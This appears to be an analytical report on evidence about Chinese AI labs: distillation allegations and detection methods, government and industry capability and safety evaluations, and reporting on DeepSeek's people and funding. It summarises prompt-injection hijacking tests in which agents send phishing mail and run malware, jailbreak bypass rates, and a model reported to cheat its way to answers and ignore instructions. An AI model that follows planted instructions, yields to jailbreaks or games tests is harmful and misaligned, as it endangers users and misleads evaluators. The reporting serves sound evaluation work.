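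CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity at the start of July, recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and fully stopped the campaign on 28 July, by which time the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The prompts on 24 and 25 July average only four per user, so the evidence of a campaign has to come from what the prompts had in common.

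OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity was related, so the full 16,000 prompts shouldn't be counted as Moonshot's. OpenAI published no technical basis for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information "for security reasons". That is a reasonable explanation, since a lab that knows how OpenAI recognises its accounts can change its behaviour. OpenAI could still let an independent auditor examine the logs in confidence.

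The July peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, so those answers cannot have trained the launch version. Only the low-level activity in the first half of the month came early enough. The later answers could in principle have helped train October's K3.1 Pro, but no public evidence connects the two.

### Is the volume large enough to matter?

The number of exchanges can be compared with the amount of data used in the two main stages of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in R1's final fine-tuning and pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The last column below assumes that each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text. A coding session or a long piece of reasoning could produce ten times as much.

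| Alleged campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Compared with R1's 800,000 examples | Share of V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, using Claude | 150,000 | One fifth | 0.002 percent |
| Moonshot, using Claude | 3.4 million | 4 times | 0.05 percent |
| MiniMax, using Claude | 13 million | 16 times | 0.2 percent |
| Alibaba, using Claude | 28.8 million | 36 times | 0.4 percent |
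| All suspicious users on 24 and 25 July, using OpenAI's models | 16,000 | One fiftieth | 0.0002 percent |

No reported campaign collected enough of Claude's answers to replace pretraining, where a model gets most of its general knowledge. Even Alibaba's, at 20,000 tokens per exchange, would supply only about 4 percent as much text as V3's pretraining used.

In post-training, much smaller amounts of data can change a model a great deal. A set the size of R1's was enough for DeepSeek's small distilled models, so millions of good answers about coding could plausibly have improved MiniMax's or Alibaba's models. The effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 depends on what they were and how they were used. If they were carefully written answers, they could have made up a substantial part of a fine-tuning set, but they might have made no noticeable difference if they were spread across several projects or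 used up in tests and grading.

Exchanges also aren't the same as training examples. A lab throws away many of the answers it collects, but it may get several examples from one long exchange, or use Claude to write practice problems that its own model then attempts thousands of times. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's requests, so outsiders can't tie them to R1 or any other model. DeepSeek says an intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples.

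### Does Kimi K3 write like Claude?

Outsiders can look for signs of distillation without seeing anyone's logs, because a model trained on another model's answers often picks up its stylistic habits. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, about 75 texts per model. They then asked five models to name the model that wrote each text, without giving them a list of candidates.

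Three of the five detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, recognised texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at least 97 percent of the time. But they attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 did better on Moonshot's two previous releases, correctly naming Moonshot for 93 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 percent of those by K2.6.

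This change looks like strong evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, but it has another possible explanation. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, before K3 came out. It may have learned the style of the earlier Kimi models, failed to recognise K3's, and guessed a famous lab instead. The detectors often misidentify less familiar models. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for only 35 percent of texts from the eight labs other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

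Desai and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. The detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive habits for most open models they mistook for Claude, which suggests guessing. But for K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors cited the same dry wit as in Claude's texts. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that return to the opening and articles that close on a quotation, and Argon cited spaces around dashes. These habits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style, which didn't depend on the detectors' knowledge, found the same shift.

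Claude's writing therefore probably influenced K3, directly or indirectly. AI text on the web is a less convincing explanation, because it should have affected the earlier models too, and the change between K2.6 and K3 was abrupt. However, Moonshot could have acquired Claude answers that somebody else had collected, or trained K3 on the output of a model that had learned from Claude. The texts also can't show whether the influence came from Fable 5, as Kratsios alleged, or from an older Claude.

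Style doesn't always match the companies' logs. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax and Alibaba had the most exchanges with Claude, but the detectors attributed most texts by MiniMax M3, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. One possible reason is that MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, which needn't affect how a model writes a short story. Alibaba may have used what it collected in a different model. Style alone therefore can't rule out that a model learned from Claude, or show that its technical ability came from Claude.

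### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Another test uses probabilities instead of style. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, even one that another model wrote. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a low loss means the model predicts the text well. A model trained on o1's answers should have a lower loss on o1's writing than it had before that training.

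The raw loss is a poor guide because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compared each model with an earlier one from the same family:

score = loss of the earlier model − loss of the later model

Suppose the earlier model has a loss of 2.0 on o1's answers and the later one has a loss of 1.2. The score for o1 is the difference, 0.8. If the losses on Claude's answers are 1.7 and 1.1, the score for Claude is 0.6. The later model predicts Claude's answers better than o1's, but it has improved more on o1's, so by this test o1 is the more likely teacher.

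The researchers checked the method on 19 small models that they had distilled themselves, and it identified the right teacher for every one. It also identified R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1 and a seventh that other researchers had trained on R1's outputs. In one experiment, only 32 training examples left enough of a sign for the method to identify the teacher.

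These tests assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. An investigator usually has to determine first whether there was a teacher at all, which is harder. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for calling a model distilled, and it was right in 85.5 percent of the cases they had used to set it. On the seven models made by others, the same threshold was right only 53.6 percent of the time, little better than chance. Adjusting it on other models distilled from R1 raised its accuracy to 92.9 percent, but an investigator can do that only with models known to have been distilled from the suspected teacher.

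The method works poorly when the teacher model's reasoning is hidden, as o1's is. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, its accuracy at identifying R1 fell to zero.

They also applied the test to R1 itself, with an older and much smaller DeepSeek model for comparison. OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the candidates, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model from November 2024. R1 may have learned from either or neither, since any two models that write out long chains of thought will have something in common. The result therefore adds very little to OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models. The researchers called this part of their work a preliminary exploration, even though one of them works for OpenAI.

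Another test compares how models reason. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reportedly found that some Chinese models' reasoning is close to that of American models. The comparison covered six open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and only 90 problems from mathematics and programming competitions, with one reasoning sample per problem from each American model. Little hidden reasoning is on the web, so a resemblance to it would be harder to attribute to training on web text than a resemblance to published answers. But models trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem may also develop similar habits independently.

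### Models that give the wrong name

When asked who made them, Chinese models sometimes answer "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". Screenshots of such answers spread easily, but they are weak evidence of distillation. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer at least some of the time. These included models from American organisations, such as the Allen Institute for AI, and from the French company Mistral. Four of the 11 claimed to come from DeepSeek.

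A model can learn the wrong name from ordinary web pages. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have published a huge number of chatbot conversations in forum posts, articles and public datasets, and in many of them the assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. If a lab trains on web text without filtering out these pages, its model learns that an AI assistant is most likely called ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also attributes one kind of identity confusion to general training data that mentions popular services and other models.

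The same process can spread style. Web pages now contain essays by GPT and code by Claude, often unlabeled, and every model trained on recent web text learns from them to some extent. Web text is therefore a better explanation for a weak, general resemblance to American models than for a sudden, strong resemblance to one of them.

Outsiders can also wrongly clear a distilled model, because a lab can easily train it to give the right name. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested models with prompts designed to make them reveal a false identity. Microsoft's Phi-4 did not get the highest score, even though its developers openly used another model's outputs, so passing the test doesn't show that a model wasn't distilled.

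### Replies and interests

Several AI researchers and commentators objected to Kratsios' accusation against Moonshot because he had published no evidence. Others said on X that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because a model's output has no copyright, Shen reported. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist". The copyright objection is about the word "theft" and doesn't address whether Moonshot used Claude.

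The companies accuse Chinese labs of sending requests through false accounts and using the answers in a forbidden way, which is a breach of contract and perhaps fraud. Distillation doesn't involve copying a model's files, a distinction the Washington Examiner blurred when it reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract AI models. Critics point out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment. That weakens the companies' moral case, but it doesn't affect whether their logs are accurate.

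China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026) reported this in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and complained that the US agencies had provided no evidence. Neither article quotes the ministry naming an American company or model, so its accusation is weaker than Washington's by the ministry's own standard.

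American companies build on Chinese models. Perplexity retrained R1 to make R1 1776, and nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that permits this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Distillation without permission between American companies is a closer parallel to what Chinese labs are accused of. Desai and colleagues mention that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

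The accusers have a lot to gain. Chinese labs sell capable models for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and both companies would benefit from rules that made distillation harder or discouraged customers from using Chinese models. The White House published its April memo shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

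Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It wrote that Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, so their progress did not show that the controls had failed. It gave no measurement to support that claim. Anthropic added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. A lab that distills Claude does need chips to train on the answers, but Claude produces those answers on chips that Anthropic and its cloud providers run. If Chinese labs have advanced mainly by distillation, stricter control of accounts on American models might slow them more than stricter control of chips.

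## Testing capability and safety without the lab's help

Outsiders can measure how capable a Chinese lab's model is and how easily someone could misuse it, regardless of how the lab made it. They don't need the lab's permission if the weights are open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private security firms and rival labs have also run tests.

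### How an outside test works

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so Zhipu couldn't change the model during the test or see the questions. CAISI used a compressed version with 8-bit numbers because Zhipu seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It then repeated two tests for which Zhipu had published scores and got matching results, which made it less likely that a low score on another test came from a mistake in CAISI's setup.

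Small choices in how a test is run can change a score. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on the scaffold (the software that lets it run commands) and on how much text it may process before the evaluator stops it. CAISI gave all models the same limit for each test. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices, so a lab that reports a higher score than CAISI hasn't necessarily cheated.

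Evaluators also need questions the lab could not have trained on. CAISI wrote a private test called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

Safety tests measure how a model responds to people with bad intentions. In a hijacking test, the model works as an assistant with access to simulated email, calendars and documents, and the evaluator hides an attacker's instructions in one of them. The model fails if it follows those instructions. In a test of harmful requests, the evaluator asks for help with a task such as writing malware, first directly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

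### The 2025 evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the result as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI republished many of the capability scores in December, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. All the scores below are percentages:

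| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

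Lutnick's summary fits the hacking scores but is less accurate for the others. The best American model was at least 30 points ahead of V3.1 at hacking but about one point ahead on general knowledge, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 at mathematics and gpt-oss at software. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowed the gap further on some tests but still trailed Opus 4, a model from the previous May, on both hacking tests and at software.

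DeepSeek's models did much worse than the American frontier models on security. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio, so the rates could be 12 percent and 1 percent, or 60 percent and 5 percent. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested whether the models repeated official Chinese narratives.

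The evaluation also contradicted DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. One of the American models cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Measuring cost per task can give a different result from comparing price lists, because a model with cheaper tokens may need more of them.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

For its newer evaluations, CAISI combined the benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

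p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then rescales the abilities so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that scored DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind because V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

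The same method gave shorter lags for GLM-5.2 in July. UK AISI separately compared hacking ability in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Chinese model | What the evaluator compared | American model with similar results | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
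| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 (November 2025), depending on the test | 4 to 7 |

The table is only weak evidence that the overall gap shrank by two months between April and June. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored within about two points of each other on every test except a hacking one, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4-Pro an estimated 32. The July results also don't include ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which V4-Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, so some of the improvement may come from the change of tests.

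Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real companies should be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route in.

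The security firm Irregular saw the same trend. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the firm's CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of the scenarios in early 2026, and K3 did so within months.

Newspapers often express the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

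Such percentages depend heavily on the tests used. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro scored 6 percent lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 percent lower on PortBench. As models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap must shrink, even if one remains much better at harder work. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) put the lag at four months in July, which matches CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking ability but is shorter than CAISI's estimate for overall ability.

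More Chinese labs have come close to the frontier. In 2025 CAISI wrote mainly about DeepSeek, but by June 2026 the CNAS report *Red Lines* counted at least seven Chinese developers of formidable AI systems.

### Do the labs' own scores hold up?

DeepSeek's technical report presented V4-Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was six months older than those two models. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop any that DeepSeek did well on.

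| Test | Could developers have seen the questions? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 96 percent | 91 percent | 90 percent |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 81 percent | 79 percent | 74 percent |
| PortBench | No | 78 percent | 60 percent | 44 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Only a few outsiders had access | 79 percent | 63 percent | 46 percent |

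DeepSeek doesn't appear to have invented its results, since CAISI reproduced its GPQA-Diamond score. The misleading impression came from its choice of tests to report. V4-Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test but 16 points behind on PortBench, the private one. DeepSeek may have trained the model on material resembling the public questions, or PortBench may require skills that the public test doesn't. V4-Pro also did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the use of private tests can't fully explain its weaker results.

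Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.3 did better on FrontierSWE, an outside test made up of difficult software projects. It ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3 ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, so the result doesn't come from software Zhipu designed around its own model.

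Hacking scores also vary with the kind of task. In June 2026 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, CAISI measured 21 percent for GLM-5.2, 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 41 percent for GPT-5.5. Both results could be true if GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the American models at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them.

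*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) used the hacking skill of the earlier GLM-5.1 to argue against the White House's claim that distilled models only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. CAISI's results partly support both sides. V4-Pro looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but Zhipu's models also showed real hacking skill in tests Zhipu didn't choose.

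### Which model is cheaper?

CAISI's second comparison of DeepSeek's prices reversed the result of its first. It compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar in both price and performance. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

The range is wide partly because the two companies charge differently for the text a model reads. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek charges $1.74 for a million new input tokens, $0.0145 if the same text is already stored from an earlier request, and $3.48 for a million output tokens. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini are $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. If an agent rereads a million stored tokens and writes 20,000, V4-Pro would cost about 8 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 17. But reading 100,000 new tokens and writing a 2,000-token summary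 would cost 18 cents with V4-Pro and 8 with GPT-5.4 mini, so either company could truthfully advertise its model as about half the price of the other's by choosing which task to compare.

### Hijacking and harmful requests in newer models

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of these attempts succeeded. Zhipu could have trained the model to resist published attacks, so CAISI also had a program invent new ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open models, but fewer than the closed American models.

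GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was framed. CAISI made 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. But when CAISI told it to build an exploit as a technical exercise, it never refused in ten tasks of up to 300 messages each. An attacker who doesn't mention a criminal purpose could therefore get a lot of help. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

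GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

### The warning about GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and promoted its hacking ability. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Zhipu's own figures, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5 percent, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

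On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but anyone could download GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders.

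Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so outside confirmation matters. There is plenty of it for the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing a scenario once doesn't show that the model is reliable, but an attacker can often try again.

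Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Zhipu's own figures are consistent with this. The company reported 54.4 percent on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, as the journalists Baptista and Chen noted. For GLM-5.2, American testers had measured 21 percent and British testers 24 percent, in separate July publications. CAISI measured 57 percent for Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. If Zhipu ran the test in a similar way, GLM-5.3 nearly matched in August what Mythos Preview could do in April.

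Zhipu's figures also show how much the best American models had improved by then. Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, scored 78 percent on ExploitBench. In a separate timed test, it completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

Anthropic measured the bypass rates itself, and they are harder to compare with other results because they depend on the requests and techniques an evaluator chooses. They are plausible, since CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a program that checks only answers will overrate the skill of a model that breaks a test's rules to get them right.

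### What the labs publish about severe risks

The Chinese labs publish far more about what their models can do than about how someone could misuse them. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI compared its test results with Zhipu's wherever it could, but Zhipu had reported none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. DeepSeek clarified R1's safety in its *Nature* paper only in response to the referees.

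Zhipu disclosed more about GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it published hacking scores, including comparisons unfavourable to itself, delayed the weights while it assessed and strengthened the safeguards, and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. But the scores also advertised the model, and they don't measure how often the safeguards fail. Zhipu can verify the users of its own service, but it can't check who downloads the weights or what they do with them.

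### Objections to the comparisons

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, and its 2025 announcement read partly like an advertisement for them. That is a good reason to ignore Lutnick's rhetoric, but it doesn't explain the test scores. CAISI has since reported that V4-Pro was often cheaper than its American counterpart and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, including ExploitBench. But CAISI keeps PortBench and the hijacking test private so that labs can't train on them, which means readers have to trust CAISI for those results.

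In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Chinese models without the filters that a company would add to its service. The American models kept their filters only for the security and safeguard tests, where the difference may seem unfair. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

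CAISI's safeguard comparison is fair for readers who plan to download a model or who worry about criminals doing so. It even favored the Chinese models, because an attacker with the weights can remove the trained refusals altogether. But the results don't measure how safe DeepSeek's app is for its users, and CAISI warned that tests through the labs' own services could turn out differently.

The results also don't show which lab better trained the model itself to refuse. An evaluator could find out by running the harmful requests on Claude and GPT without their outer filters. A simpler check would be to compare the Chinese models with an American open-weight model, which also has no filter once someone downloads it. CAISI included one such model, gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation, but its announcement gave a single combined figure of 8 percent for the American models' results on harmful requests.

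## Reporting on people, money and decisions inside the labs

Outsiders use interviews, author lists, company filings and insiders' accounts to find out what testing a model can't show, such as who built it, who paid for it or why the lab delayed its release. Most of the insiders won't give their names.

### Liang Wenfeng's interviews

Before DeepSeek became famous, Liang gave two interviews to 暗涌Waves, a Chinese business outlet owned by the news site 36Kr. A January 2025 Reuters profile, which the broker Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, mentions no other interviews. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said he had created DeepSeek as a separate company because its language models had no direct connection with finance. Foreign readers know the second, from July 2024, mainly through ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: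 The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*.

Liang spoke with most authority about his own plans. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek didn't intend to raise money in the short term and would keep publishing its models. It took no outside investment for almost two years afterward, and it was still releasing weights in late 2026. He had less authority when comparing Chinese labs with foreign ones, because he couldn't see OpenAI's training records. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, twice as much because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

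Chinese business reporters also learn quickly about upheavals at the labs. In March 2026 Junyang Lin, the lead researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, announced on X that he was stepping down, and 36Kr reported on an emergency meeting at Alibaba's lab on 4 March. Willison, who quoted the article, thought a reorganisation had triggered the resignation but had not confirmed it. Lin's post confirms that he resigned but doesn't establish the reason.

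### The leaked investor meeting

In late July 2026, a transcript of Liang's remarks to investors spread across the Chinese internet. According to the bilingual version on Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the company Guiji Zhineng had compiled the transcript from more than three hours of discussion and lightly edited it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the text and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it.

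The meeting almost certainly took place. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a "four-hour meeting" with investors a month before the transcript leaked. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported its main message, that Liang put research towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) ahead of profit. Fan and Li's sources said that Liang's frustration over the posts was one reason DeepSeek suspended its next funding round. Together, these reports make it likely that the transcript is broadly genuine, although a forgery might also have angered Liang.

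Individual sentences are less certain without a recording. For example, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quotation is accurate, it is the closest anyone at DeepSeek has come to admitting that the company uses restricted hardware. The quotation doesn't specify which chips or how DeepSeek got them. Four months later, Will DePue analyzed V4's weights and found traces of Blackwell chips. That finding makes the remark more believable because it didn't rely on the transcript.

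Liang was also trying to sell shares, so investors had reason to discount his suggestion that business customers might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars that year. His reported comments that China depends on Nvidia and still lags behind the United States are more credible, since they could have discouraged investors.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. Scholars can check such claims because DeepSeek's papers list their authors, whose earlier publications usually name a university or employer.

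Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, identified the 223 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's first five main papers and could confidently trace the careers of 201. Of these, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones, according to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank that published the study. Forty-nine had held a research position in the United States, most for a year or less.

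A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. If the 85 authors with unknown affiliations had all stayed in China, the share would rise to 65 percent, and if none had, it would fall to 41 percent. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent, because recent graduates of Chinese universities are likely to have left the fewest records.

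The results fit Liang's general claim that the team trained mostly in China, but they suggest that his statement about V2 was too strong. Thirty-one people are credited on all seven papers, presumably including V2's, and the update lists only ten of them as never having left Chinese institutions. Some of the other 21 may have incomplete records or may have spent only a few months abroad, and Liang might not have counted them as returning from overseas.

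The study is less informative about how experienced the researchers were when DeepSeek hired them. The median number of citations per author rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the increase to the success of DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. In 2025 they used the core team's average of more than 1,500 citations to argue that DeepSeek's success didn't come from inexperienced talent. But the team's median was only about 700, so a few heavily cited people must have raised the average.

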